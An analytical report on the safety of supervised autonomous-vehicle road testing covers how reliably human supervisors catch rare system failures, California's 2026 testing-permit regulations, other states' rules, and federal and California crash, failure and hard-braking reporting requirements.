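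In studies that tested drivers both with and without a takeover request, the request shortened the takeover by 0.58 seconds on average. Across all the studies, the raw average was 2.75 seconds with a request and 2.40 without, but this does not mean that requests slow drivers down, because experiments with requests more often involved higher levels of automation. At those levels, drivers tended to have other things to do and more time to respond, both of which lengthen takeovers.

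Having no warning probably delays a driver's response by more than 0.58 seconds. Researchers need a definite starting point to time a response, such as the moment an obstacle appears, and a car that gradually drifts out of its lane may not provide one. Average takeover times also leave out anyone who never responds. About half of the test-track drivers who crashed never steered, and none of them braked, so an average for that experiment would omit many of the most serious failures.

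Zhang and colleagues warn that collisions depend on the slowest responses rather than the average, and that their analysis cannot establish how much time is enough to be safe. They did find that conditions with slower average responses also tend to have more variable ones, with a correlation of 0.82 between average and spread.

Comparing people who supervise a car with people who drive it themselves may be more useful for judging supervised testing. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* makes this comparison in a simulator. When a hazard developed, the supervisors acted later and had less time left before a collision. Most of the manual drivers acted before the hazard forced them to.

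### From simulators to trained supervisors

Only 5 of the 129 takeover studies used a real car. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so participants may respond with less urgency than they would on a road. The measured takeover times may therefore be inaccurate for real traffic, but the direction of the effects is more likely to hold.

The participants also differ from test supervisors, who expect failures, may have practised takeovers on a closed course, and usually work under a ban on phones. The pooled results suggest that practice shortens the response by about a second, being able to anticipate the request by about half a second, and having no device in the hand by 1.33 seconds. These effects come from different experiments, so they cannot be added together, but a trained supervisor who is watching the road should respond faster than the average participant.

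However, a supervisor may be less likely to be watching than the test-track drivers were. They met a hazard after half an hour, while a supervisor can work for weeks without seeing a serious failure. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse the effect of drowsiness or of long periods of automated driving, because many of the studies did not record them.

Professionals in other fields also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These rates are the upper ends of the published figures, not typical values, and searching an X-ray image is a different task from watching traffic. Still, they make it hard to argue that training and responsibility are enough to prevent misses.

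The takeover times are therefore probably longer than a trained supervisor would need once she has noticed a failure and knows she must act. They are of little use for estimating how often she will notice one.

### When a better system makes testing riskier

The more supervisors' attention falls in response to better software, the less the public gains from it. Suppose a system fails once per 1,000 miles, its supervisors miss 1% of the failures, and its developer then makes failures ten times rarer.

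| Miss rate after the improvement | Uncaught failures | Risk compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unchanged) | One per 1,000,000 miles | One tenth |
| 5% | One per 200,000 miles | Half |
| 10% | One per 100,000 miles | The same |
| 20% | One per 50,000 miles | Double |

If a system improves tenfold but its supervisors' miss rate rises fivefold, the risk to the public only halves. If the miss rate rises more than tenfold, the improved system is more dangerous to test than the old one.

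This effect is limited because supervisors cannot miss more than 100% of failures. Their miss rate can rise more than tenfold only if it starts below 10%, so better software could make a fleet more dangerous only if its supervisors were good to begin with. If real supervisors missed 28% of failures, as the test-track drivers did, a tenfold improvement in the software would cut the risk by at least 64%, even if the supervisors then caught no failures.

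Laboratory data give some idea of how quickly the miss rate rises as targets become rarer. When Wolfe and colleagues made tools 50 times rarer in the images volunteers searched, the miss rate rose about fourfold. But because there were fewer tools to miss, volunteers would have missed 3 per 1,000 images, down from 35 when tools were common. If supervisors behaved the same way, they would miss a larger share of failures as software improved, but testing would still become much safer.

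In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for much rarer targets, using data from a game in which players screen baggage for illegal items. Players missed 8% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The miss rate was about nine times as high for the rarest items, while the two frequency cut-offs differ only about sevenfold. For items close to the cut-offs, the miss rate would therefore have risen by more than the frequency fell. Most items probably differed more in frequency than that, so players may still have missed fewer of the ultra-rare items in total.

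Failures in a test fleet can be far rarer than either set of targets. At an average of 25 mph, a car takes 40 hours to cover 1,000 miles, so the supervisor in the example would face a failure about once in a working week of driving, and about once every ten weeks after the improvement. Even in the rare condition, the volunteers searching for tools saw a tool in one of every 100 images, which probably meant one every few minutes.

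None of these experiments measured how trained supervisors' miss rates change as an automated car fails less often. They give good reason to expect supervisors to miss a larger share of failures when failures are rarer, but they don't show whether that increase would cancel out the benefit of having fewer failures. A developer would have to measure its supervisors' miss rate before and after a software improvement to show that the improvement had made its road tests safer.

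## What must a developer and its supervisors show before testing starts?

A regulator could require a developer to measure its supervisors' miss rate before testing on public roads. California does not, although Cannon (2026), in *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, counts the regulations the California DMV adopted in April 2026 among the most comprehensive in the country. Those regulations specify in detail who may supervise a test car and require that person to pay attention, but they do not require anyone to check whether the person does.

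### Preparing to apply

California charges developers a basic fee of $3,600, which covers up to ten prototype cars and 20 supervisors for two years. Each further set of up to ten cars and 20 supervisors costs $50.

Before applying, the developer must test its cars under controlled conditions that simulate each operational design domain where it plans to operate them. It must also have "reasonably determined" that the cars are safe to operate in those domains. The regulation does not specify a test the cars must pass, so the developer decides when they are ready for traffic.

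The developer must also prove, with insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance, that it could pay $5 million in damages for deaths, injuries and damage to property. Autoblog (2014) reported the same sum in California's 2014 rules, so inflation has reduced its real value, and it does not rise with fleet size. Such cover mainly compensates victims. It may also prevent some crashes, because an insurer that would have to pay has a reason to ask how a company oversees its supervisors, though a company that insures itself has no outside insurer to ask.

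The application identifies every supervisor and every car, including the version of the car's driving software. Some vehicles cannot get a permit, including motorcycles, tankers carrying bulk liquids and trucks with oversize loads.

### The safety case

Since April 2026, applicants have also had to submit a comprehensive description of their safety case. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Tester (AVT) Program for Manufacturer's Testing Permit* (2020), an earlier brochure for applicants, did not include this requirement. At that time a developer needed little more than its own controlled tests, proof of financial cover, a training programme and supervisors with acceptable driving records.

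As the California DMV defines it, a safety case must argue that the developer's engineering leaves no "unreasonable risk" of a crash, an injury or a death. The regulation lists 14 elements that the description has to address, ten of which apply to supervised testing:

- the intended use and its likely hazards
- the design of the system
- its integration into the vehicle
- verification and validation tests
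- interaction between people and the system
- safety management
- fleet operations and maintenance
- incident response
- the response to crashes
- cybersecurity

The other four apply only to driverless testing and commercial deployment. They are the operational design domain, remote operations, dealings with police and firefighters, and misuse by passengers.

None of the ten elements is specifically about the supervisor. This is strange, because a developer whose prototype needs human intervention every 1,000 miles can honestly argue only that the system is safe when supervised. For this reason, Koopman and Osyk wanted a safety case for road tests to include evidence of how well supervisors perform. A developer could put that evidence under "operational safety", which the regulation requires it to demonstrate, or under safety management. But the regulation does not require the evidence itself,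 and a developer with poor figures has a reason to leave them out.

The safety case is more useful for identifying a badly run company. An applicant must describe its safety policy and how it manages risks, checks that its measures work and promotes safety among its staff. It must also give examples of safety incidents it detected and explain how it responded. Uber's testing group, which had no safety division, would have struggled to provide this information in early 2018.

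Developers objected to California's idea of a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, commenters complained that it goes further than industry definitions such as the one in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. The DMV rejected the complaint. The blog also contrasts the requirement with the voluntary self-assessments that federal regulators have encouraged for nearly a decade, in which manufacturers have tended to describe their products only in general terms.

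The DMV has ten business days to tell an applicant whether its documents are complete. It then has no deadline for reviewing their substance, and it may consult outside experts on the safety case. If it finds a deficiency, the applicant gets a reasonable time to correct it. The DMV must approve an application that is "sufficient" and meets all requirements, but as Inside Global Tech points out, the DMV decides what is sufficient.

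### Who may supervise

Each supervisor, or "autonomous vehicle test driver" in California's terms, needs an individual permit and must carry it in the car. To get one, the supervisor has to meet these conditions:

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Employment | Works for the manufacturer as an employee, contractor or other authorised person |
| Licence | Has held a valid driving licence for the past three years |
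| Driving record | Has no more than one violation point, and was not at fault in a crash that injured or killed anyone |
| Alcohol and drugs | Has no conviction or licence suspension for driving under the influence in the past ten years |
| Training | Has completed the manufacturer's training programme |
| Continuing checks | Is enrolled in the Employer Pull Notice Program, through which the DMV notifies employers of changes to a driver's record |

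The conditions apply for as long as the supervisor holds the permit. If a new conviction takes her over the limit, the manufacturer must remove her immediately and may not reinstate her until it verifies that she qualifies again.

Checking driving records is cheap, and it keeps out people with a history of dangerous driving. But a driving record contains only what the police, courts and insurers learn of. A supervisor who watches television while the car drives without incident gets no violation points. The record also comes from driving by hand, which is a different job from monitoring automation. No study in the previous section showed that people with clean licences are better at noticing rare failures.

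The manufacturer, not the state, certifies that a supervisor is competent. It designs the training programme and sends the DMV a course outline and description. The programme must include:

- instruction in the system's capabilities and limitations, partly behind the wheel with an experienced test driver
- defensive driving, with practice in recovering from hazardous situations
- instruction that matches the supervisor's experience to the maturity of the system

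The last of these is sensible because a novice should not learn the job in the least predictable prototype. Practice in recovering from hazards probably helps too, since drivers in the pooled experiments took over faster after their first takeover.

The regulation sets no minimum number of training hours, requires no final exam, and does not mention complacency or the vigilance decrement. Uber's three-week course probably covered most of the same topics, and detailed classroom training did not prevent crashes on the Volvo test track.

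In California, training for people who drive test vehicles remotely must include an assessment of their knowledge and their readiness for each type of task, and the manufacturer must describe how it will prevent fatigue and the errors it causes. The regulation has no equivalent provisions for people who sit in an ordinary test car all day, even though they may have only two or three seconds to prevent a crash.

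### Extra rules for trucks

Supervisors of heavy vehicles, which California defines as those rated at 10,001 pounds or more, must also follow the working-hours rules for commercial drivers and join a drug and alcohol testing programme. A supervisor who breaks the programme's rules must stop work immediately and complete a formal return-to-duty process before resuming.

The regulation sets no limit on working hours for supervisors of lighter vehicles, and the truck limits are not strict for monitoring work. Federal law generally lets drivers carrying goods drive up to 11 hours after ten hours off duty, whereas Uber set a four-hour limit after the Tempe crash. The federal limits are meant for people who are driving and mainly prevent exhaustion, but a well-rested supervisor can still lose concentration in the first half hour.

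### A duty to pay attention, but no monitoring

California legally requires supervisors to pay attention. A manufacturer may test only if the supervisor "has situational awareness" of the system and the vehicle in relation to their surroundings, or is actively monitoring the vehicle and can take control immediately. The supervisor must also know the system's limitations and be able to drive safely in all the conditions the tests are likely to involve.

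Read literally, the "or" would allow testing by a person who is aware of the situation but cannot take over. The regulation's definition of a test driver largely rules this out, because it describes someone who is expected to monitor the road, supervise the system and be able to take over at any time.

A change to the wording of the prohibition on operating test vehicles may matter more. An earlier version, California Code of Regulations' *Prohibitions on Operation on Public Roads*, barred a manufacturer from operating a test vehicle unless the driver was in the seat, monitoring the vehicle and able to take over. The prohibition now requires a driver in the seat who is "tasked with supervising" the vehicle. A manufacturer can assign that task to someone who then looks at a phone. Inattention still breaches the separate duty of awareness, but this prohibition no longer clearly covers it.

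In either version, the DMV needs a way to find out that a supervisor has stopped watching. The regulation does not require a camera in the cabin, a measure of attention, or a review of whether supervisors took over when they should have. Test vehicles must be able to store data from the automated system's sensors for at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the regulation does not require this data to include footage of the supervisor. Investigators could reconstruct what the Tempe supervisor was doing because Uber had chosen to install a camera.

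The application paperwork does not appear to fill the gap, because the checklist in California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Tester (AVT) Program Manufacturer's Testing Permit Application Guide* includes nothing about monitoring attention. The guide explains how to complete form OL 311. Manufacturers must give each supervisor's name, licence number, training completion date and date of enrolment in the Employer Pull Notice Program. They must also certify the supervisor's record and attach the training programme and proof of financial cover.

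The guide also suggests optional questions for a safety case to answer. One is about managing fatigue, but only among remote operators. The questions on human-machine interaction cover how the vehicle communicates with passengers and other road users, but not how it keeps its supervisor alert or how anyone would know if it had failed to.

California therefore requires less than the NTSB recommended to Arizona after the Tempe crash, which was that every applicant submit a plan for managing the risk of inattentive supervisors. A regulator can require a plan without prescribing a particular device, and there are reasons not to prescribe one, since even a gaze-tracking camera can miss inattention. One company might propose a camera and weekly reviews of footage, another might propose a second person in the car, and the DMV could compare the two.

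### The mileage steps

A developer that wants to test without anyone in the driver's seat must first complete a minimum number of supervised miles on public roads throughout the operational design domain. It must complete more supervised miles before making certain changes to its driverless tests.

| Vehicle | Before the first driverless permit | Before a listed change |
|---|---|---|
| Low-speed (top speed above 20 and up to 25 mph) | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
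| Other light vehicles | 50,000 miles | 25,000 miles |
| Heavy vehicles | 500,000 miles, up to 400,000 of them outside California | 250,000 miles, up to 200,000 of them outside California |

The developer must keep its permit for supervised testing or it loses its driverless permit. Each stage before commercial service has its own minimum mileage. According to Inside Global Tech, a light vehicle needs at least 100,000 test miles in total before driverless deployment, and a heavy one needs a million, including 200,000 in California.

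Ten cars averaging 25 mph for eight hours a day would reach the 50,000-mile minimum for cars in only 25 days. Ten trucks averaging 50 mph for ten hours a day would take 100 days to reach the 500,000-mile minimum for trucks.

The truck requirement is a much better test because it covers a greater distance. By RAND's figures, a system that injured people ten times as often as the national average would have about a 2% chance of covering 500,000 miles without injuring anyone, compared with roughly two in three over 50,000 miles. The longer test could still miss smaller differences, since a system that injured people twice as often as average would have a 46% chance of injuring no one.

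These miles are also supervised, so a clean record reflects the system and the supervisor together. If the supervisor prevents nine injuries out of ten, the system can look ten times safer than it will be without her. The DMV can partly correct for this, because the applicant must describe the past year's system failures, collisions and episodes of hard braking. But the regulation sets no maximum number of failures, so the DMV has to decide whether the applicant's record over the required distance is good enough.

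The mileage rule also does not require the developer to drive all the miles with the same software. A developer must drive more supervised miles if it makes any of seven changes to a driverless operation, such as expanding to a new area, road type or time of day, or raising the top speed by more than 15 mph. Installing a new version of the driving software is not one of the seven. The DMV's guide includes a question about how applicants verify compliance "as software versions change", but answering it is optional. A developer could therefore complete 50,000 supervised miles, revise its software substantially and use the new version in driverless tests.

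The reason for this is practical. Developers may update their software every few weeks, and requiring 25,000 new miles for each update would halt testing or discourage them from fixing defects. A rule that distinguished minor corrections from major revisions would avoid that problem, but someone would have to classify each update.

For trucks, California accepts up to 400,000 miles driven elsewhere if the developer provides data on mileage, system failures, collisions and hard braking. It does not require evidence of how the developer selected, trained or monitored the supervisors there. Lax supervision could therefore make the record look better than it should.

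### How other states control entry

Several states ask for much less than California does. New York requires an application, a $5 million insurance policy and a licensed driver behind the wheel, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025). Hawaii requires a permit and a driver in the vehicle, according to the publisher's page on that state (J. J. Keller, 2025). Washington has a pilot programme in which developers certify themselves, according to the Washington State Legislature. From October 2022, they had to give the state specified information to test on public roads.

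The table compares some of these rules with those of Arizona and Pennsylvania, which the section on the Tempe crash described.

| State and date of the rules described | How a developer gets to test with a supervisor | What the state asks of the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2026 | DMV reviews an application and a safety case | Clean record, training, individual permit, duty of awareness |
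| New York, 2025 | Application and $5 million of insurance | Driving licence; sits behind the wheel |
| Hawaii, 2025 | Permit | Present in the vehicle |
| Pennsylvania, 2018 | State guidance on testing | Above 25 mph, either a second person in the car or enhanced training |
| Arizona, 2019 | No application | Obeys ordinary traffic law |

Pennsylvania's guidance was stricter than California's current rules in one respect. It called for a second person in the vehicle unless the developer gave a single supervisor more training, whereas California never requires a second person for ordinary supervised tests. A colleague in the passenger seat can immediately notice a supervisor using a phone, which a licence check cannot reveal. The training option let developers avoid paying a second salary, but it is the weaker option if the danger is that supervisors know what to do and stop watching anyway.

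### Light entry or expert review?

Supporters of light entry rules argue that such rules let developers start quickly and attract testing to a state. Developers can move their fleets, and a state that delays them may lose the jobs without making its neighbours' roads any safer. Cannon writes that California had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona, despite being home to several autonomous trucking companies. Aurora, a Silicon Valley company, has been testing trucks in Texas, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026).

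Aurora's trucks are poor evidence that demanding entry conditions drive developers away, because California banned autonomous vehicles of their weight until April 2026. Cars are a better comparison. By the time of the NTSB's report on Tempe, California had issued 62 permits for supervised testing, even though Arizona then required no application. California did not yet require a safety case for those permits, so they cannot show how developers will respond to the new rules.

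Some truck companies have welcomed these conditions. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reported that a vice president of Kodiak, which develops automated trucks, said they "allow innovation to proceed" while keeping strong state oversight. Kodiak has good reason to speak well of the conditions because it has just gained access to one of the country's largest freight markets, but its interest in entering that market suggests that it does not consider them prohibitive.

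Light entry requirements also avoid asking officials to judge technology they may not understand. NHTSA refused to make self-assessments compulsory, arguing that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate them. A motor vehicle department that mostly issues licences could approve a weak safety case because it was long and well written, and the permit would give the public false confidence.

Expert review is meant to address that problem, which is partly why the NTSB recommended it to Arizona. A human factors specialist would know to ask how long supervisors work without a break and who looks at the camera footage. Expert review also lets the regulator demand changes before testing exposes the public to the risk.

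Using reviewers also has drawbacks. Companies worry about showing trade secrets to outsiders, and the DMV told them that its contracts would include confidentiality terms to address this. A review without a deadline can hurt a small company that is running out of money more than it hurts a large one. The regulations also do not define "unreasonable risk", as Inside Global Tech notes, so two applicants with similar evidence might get different decisions.

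A state could reduce the delay by matching the depth of its review to the danger of the test. Ten cars at 25 mph with two people in each need less scrutiny than a fleet of trucks on a motorway with one person in each cab. California already varies its mileage requirements by weight and speed, but it lists the same safety-case elements for supervised testing of every vehicle.

California's rules may change before anyone can judge their results. According to its *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026), the California DMV published its proposal in April 2025 and held a public hearing that June. It then revised the text before adopting it. Inside Global Tech reports that the California Teamsters, a trade union, have promised legal action against the final rules, and that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn or negate them.

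## Which events must be reported, and what do the reports prove?

Once a developer's test cars are on the road, regulators learn of most problems from the developer. In the United States, developers must report certain crashes to the federal government. California also makes them report system failures, mileage and hard braking, which can reveal a defect before anyone gets hurt.

### Crashes

NHTSA introduced its Standing General Order in 2021 to learn about crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies only to the companies it names, and there were 106 of them in May 2026. Its definition of an automated driving system includes prototypes, with or without a safety driver, so supervised test cars come under its stricter rules.

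| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody dies | Report | Report | Five days |
| Somebody goes to hospital for treatment | Report | Report | Five days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report | Report | Five days |
| An airbag deploys | Report | Report | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing away | Report | No report | Five days |
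| Property damage will probably exceed $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Damage is smaller, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Damage is smaller, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report | None |

The five-day rules apply to everyone in the crash, so a developer must file a report even if the only airbag that deployed was in the other car. But a passenger's bruises do not by themselves require a report if she declines to go to hospital.

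A test car can be "involved" in a crash that it contributed to without touching anything, such as when it brakes sharply and the car behind swerves into a fence. The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from a complaint, a lawsuit or a news story that it has not verified. The company must send an update if it later learns something materially different, such as that an injury was worse than it thought.

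A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, or if somebody merely tried to switch it on. In Tempe, Uber's system disengaged 0.02 seconds before impact, so under a rule based only on the moment of impact, that crash would have counted as manual driving.

NHTSA says the 30-second window allows for the handover and for "mode confusion", in which a driver is unsure whether the automation is in control. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association that represents most large carmakers, wants to shorten the window to five seconds, which it says would match European rules.

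At 45 mph, a car travels about 600 metres in 30 seconds and 100 metres in five. The longer window will capture some crashes unrelated to the automation, in which the driver made an ordinary mistake well after taking over, but the shorter one would miss some crashes that the automation started. Suppose a supervisor swerves around a stopped lorry that the car has not detected, struggles to regain control, and hits a barrier eight seconds later. Under a five-second rule, the developer would not have to report the crash. Missing reports are a bigger problem than irrelevant ones, because NHTSA can discard irrelevant reports fairly easily but cannot investigate crashes it does not know about.

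### What the 2025 amendment dropped

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that killed somebody, sent somebody to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user. They now have five. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while its own follow-up often did not begin for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about especially noteworthy crashes. The longer deadline therefore probably does little to hinder investigations.

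The amendment also ended several other duties:

- reporting Level 2 crashes in which a tow-away was the only trigger
- reporting minor crashes in which another vehicle hit an automated one
- sending a second report about a crash that another company had already reported, unless the information differed
- updating reports at set intervals when nothing had changed
- confirming each month that there was nothing to report

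Most of these changes only cut paperwork, but the loss of reports on minor crashes could matter for supervised testing. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases in which a stationary car was hit through no fault of its own, and it had found that "fender benders" seldom led to useful investigations. But a test car that brakes for a shadow may also be hit from behind. If the damage is $1,000 or less, the developer no longer has to report the crash, even though it exposed a defect. Few such reports may be lost in practice, because minor damage to a car full of sensors can easily cost more than $1,000, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation.

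Ending the monthly confirmations also has a drawback. If a company sends nothing, NHTSA cannot tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them.

### How secure is the order?

In late 2024, the president-elect's transition team recommended repealing NHTSA's crash-reporting order because it required "excessive" data collection, according to Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, which cited Reuters. NHTSA instead trimmed the order and set it to run for three years from 24 April 2025.

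NHTSA also needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget, because the Paperwork Reduction Act lets people ignore a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number. The office last approved the order's reporting requirements in March 2023, for three years. In May 2026, NHTSA sought another three years in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). NHTSA had requested an "extension" of a current approval in its first notice, in March, but in May it requested the "reinstatement" of a previous one, which suggests that the approval may have lapsed in between.

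NHTSA has been planning for some time to replace the order with a permanent regulation. When the order was still due to expire in April 2026, the agency was considering a wider range of reportable incidents and mandatory reporting of fleet size and mileage, according to the law firm Honigman's alert *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. In May 2026 the agency still intended to write a regulation, but it declined to add mileage to the existing order.

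Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also a law firm's alert, reports that NHTSA withdrew the voluntary programme it had proposed in January 2025. The programme could have been another source of information, because participants would have had to report and publish details about their vehicles.

### Too much reporting or too little?

NHTSA expects 110 companies to send it 9,574 reports a year, including updates, at about two hours each. It estimates that this will take 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 before the amendment, and cost about $2.4 million. The average company would spend about 175 hours and $22,000.

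The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replies that NHTSA's estimate of the hours required counts only the crashes companies report, although companies must check every crash they hear about to decide whether to report it. Under older federal rules, companies submitted about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. If each took half an hour to check, that would add 9,000 hours a year, equal to nearly half of NHTSA's total. The work will also grow, because about half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year were available with a hands-on Level 2 system. The alliance wants NHTSA to stop requiring Level 2 reports altogether, exempt minor property damage and prevent states from imposing their own reporting requirements.

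This objection has some merit for carmakers with millions of customers, but much less for a developer that owns its test cars, employs the people in them and records what the sensors detect. NHTSA expects companies with automated driving systems to monitor all their crashes anyway. Even if the agency has badly underestimated the cost of Level 2 reporting, that is a poor reason to relax the rules for test fleets.

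Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, is concerned about crashes that companies never hear of. It cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise. Ford learned of one, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other, in Philadelphia, when NTSB investigators contacted it a month after the crash. Ford had been collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed the programme to transmit crash information. Consumer Reports argues that a company with the technical ability to monitor its cars should be required to find and report their crashes.

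Its objection to secrecy is more important for supervised tests. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the name of the automation version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. Readers would expect the narrative to explain what the supervisor was doing, which is what they most need to know to judge whether supervision worked. A narrative may contain trade secrets, but a supervisor's inattention is not a trade secret. NHTSA can still read the confidential text, but it cannot pass it on to state governments.

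NHTSA received 14 comments on the renewal, most of them supportive, and left the order unchanged. It rejected proposals to require reports of near misses because this would add to the reporting burden. It also rejected proposals for independent verification because this would delay the reports. It uses police records, news stories and consumer complaints to check for missing reports.

Without near-miss reports, the federal government learns almost nothing about the failures that supervisors catch. The agency's concern about the cost of these reports is fair. At its estimate of about $253 per report, a test fleet whose supervisors have to intervene once every 1,000 miles would spend about 25 cents a mile to report every intervention. But a shorter form would be cheaper, and the total cost would fall as the system improved.

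### What California adds

California requires much more. The regulation adopted in April 2026, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives developers who test with a supervisor the following reporting duties:

| Subject | What the developer sends | When |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in California | The full federal crash report | By the federal deadlines |
| System failures | The date, time, place and cause of each | Monthly |
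| Mileage | The miles each car drove in autonomous mode | Monthly |
| Hard braking by the automated system | What the system perceived, how far away it was, how fast the gap was closing and how hard the car braked | Monthly |
| Police notices of alleged traffic violations in autonomous mode | The notice or information about the incident | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority review |

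A developer that has nothing to report for crashes, failures, mileage or hard braking must tell the DMV so. If NHTSA rescinds its federal crash-reporting order, developers must still follow the order's June 2025 requirements in California.

The mileage reports fill the largest gap in the federal data. Suppose a fleet reports 12 system failures in 30,000 miles, or one per 2,500 miles. With so few failures, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 1,400 miles to one per 4,800. That range is wide, but the DMV could not estimate a rate at all without the mileage.

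Police notices are useful because they do not depend on the developer or its supervisor recognising that anything went wrong. Officers have been able to issue them since July 2026, but only for violations they happen to see.

The duties to report failures, mileage and hard braking began 120 days after the regulation took effect, so no earlier than the end of July 2026. By October 2026 there could be only a few months of data, too little to establish a trend for most fleets.

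### When is braking hard enough to report?

The DMV set a numerical threshold for reporting braking events, which leaves developers less room to argue about what counts. On roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher, a developer must report an event if the automated system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph).

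Take a car that slows from 13 to 9 metres per second (29 to 20 mph) at a steady 5.5 metres per second squared. The time is the change in speed divided by the deceleration:

**(13 − 9) / 5.5 = 0.73 seconds**

The developer must report the event on a road with a 35 mph limit because the car brakes hard enough, for long enough, and loses enough speed, but it need not report the same manoeuvre on a road with a 30 mph limit. It need not report the event on either road if the car releases the brakes after half a second, because the car has then lost only 2.75 metres per second.

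These reports should be good at revealing false alarms, because the developer must state how the system classified whatever it braked for, and one of the options is "no recognized object". If a fleet often brakes hard for nothing, the DMV can find out before another driver rear-ends one of the cars.

Braking reports are much worse at revealing hazards that the system misses. If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian and the supervisor brakes instead, no report is required, because only braking by the automated system counts. The speed limit rule also leaves out many city streets, where a test car is likely to meet more pedestrians. If the DMV included those streets, it would receive more reports, many of them about ordinary stops in traffic, but developers could generate them automatically from the car's data.

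A count of hard braking also gives developers a reason to make their cars brake more gently. Before the Tempe crash, Uber suppressed emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. A developer that wanted better figures could limit braking to 4.9 metres per second squared and have nothing to report, but its cars would take longer to stop in an emergency. The DMV therefore has to read a low count alongside the crash and failure reports.

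### From disengagements to system failures

Before the 2026 regulation, California developers sent the DMV an annual disengagement report. It covered disengagements that followed a technology failure or were needed for safe operation, and gave the miles driven in autonomous mode. Outsiders could rank the companies by miles per disengagement, but this was a poor measure of safety.

Some miles are harder to drive than others. Suppose a company has ten disengagements in 10,000 miles of city driving, then adds 10,000 uneventful miles on a quiet motorway. Its rate falls from one disengagement per 1,000 miles to one per 2,000, although it has not fixed anything. A company that deliberately tests at difficult junctions, where it is most likely to find defects, will look worse than one that avoids them.

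Disengagements also vary in seriousness. One might prevent a death, while another might correct a car that has stopped too far from the kerb. Developers had to judge which disengagements were necessary for safety, so two companies could classify the same event differently. Reports were annual, so the figures could describe software that the developer had since replaced several times.

Disengagement counts still had some value. A company could compare its own counts over time on the same roads, and a sudden rise would deserve an explanation. The DMV could also see from the counts that a fleet still needed its supervisors, which crash reports might not show.

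The new reports correct some of these problems. Developers submit them monthly, with the coordinates of each failure and a description of its cause that a non-technical person can understand. The DMV can therefore see whether a car keeps failing at the same junction. Developers must also report a failure even if a simulation predicts that the car would have avoided a crash.

But developers still have to decide what counts as a system failure, which the regulation defines as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably performing its part of the driving. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, but nothing in it had broken. If the supervisor had braked in time, a developer in Uber's position might have called this a known limitation rather than a malfunction. The regulation probably does cover such cases, because the definition includes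 "degraded" performance and the list of causes includes the actions of other road users. But the developer makes the initial decision, and the DMV never sees the events the developer leaves out.

The regulation also does not require developers to report how close the car came to a collision or how quickly the supervisor responded. A takeover with three seconds to spare looks the same in a report as one with a tenth of a second, although the second was nearly a crash. The DMV can request sensor data for the 30 seconds before a failure, but only if it suspects the failure was serious.

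### Failures that leave no report

The reporting rules still don't cover many events, such as the one in the imaginary half-hour drive at the beginning of this account, when the car failed to slow for a man at the kerb and the supervisor didn't notice.

| Event | Federal crash report | California failure report | California braking report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor brakes and steers away from the bus | No, because there was no impact | Yes, if the error counts as a malfunction | No, because the supervisor braked |
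| Supervisor takes over in the rain at the system's request | No | Probably not, because the system recognised its limits | No |
| Car fails to slow for the man at the kerb | No, because there was no impact | Unclear, because nobody took over | No, because the car did not brake |
| Supervisor switches the system off to park | No | No | No |

The regulation is ambiguous about whether developers must report system failures that nobody noticed at the time. It requires them to report each time a test driver took over in response to a system failure. The next sentence requires them to report "all" system failures, regardless of what simulations predict. On its own, that sentence covers unnoticed failures, but read with the one before it, it may mean only that developers must report every such takeover.

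The broader reading would make the reports more useful, but developers could still report only the failures they know about. The regulation does not require them to search their recordings for failures their supervisors missed, and a developer that did search would have more failures to report than a competitor that did not.

Federal crash data has a similar bias. A company whose cars transmit detailed information may report more crashes because it learns of more, according to NHTSA's web page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Engadget wrote that Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes companies had reported by late 2024. It also cited a law professor who noted that Tesla had more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collected more data from them. Tesla's share of the reports therefore does not show how dangerous its cars were per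 mile.

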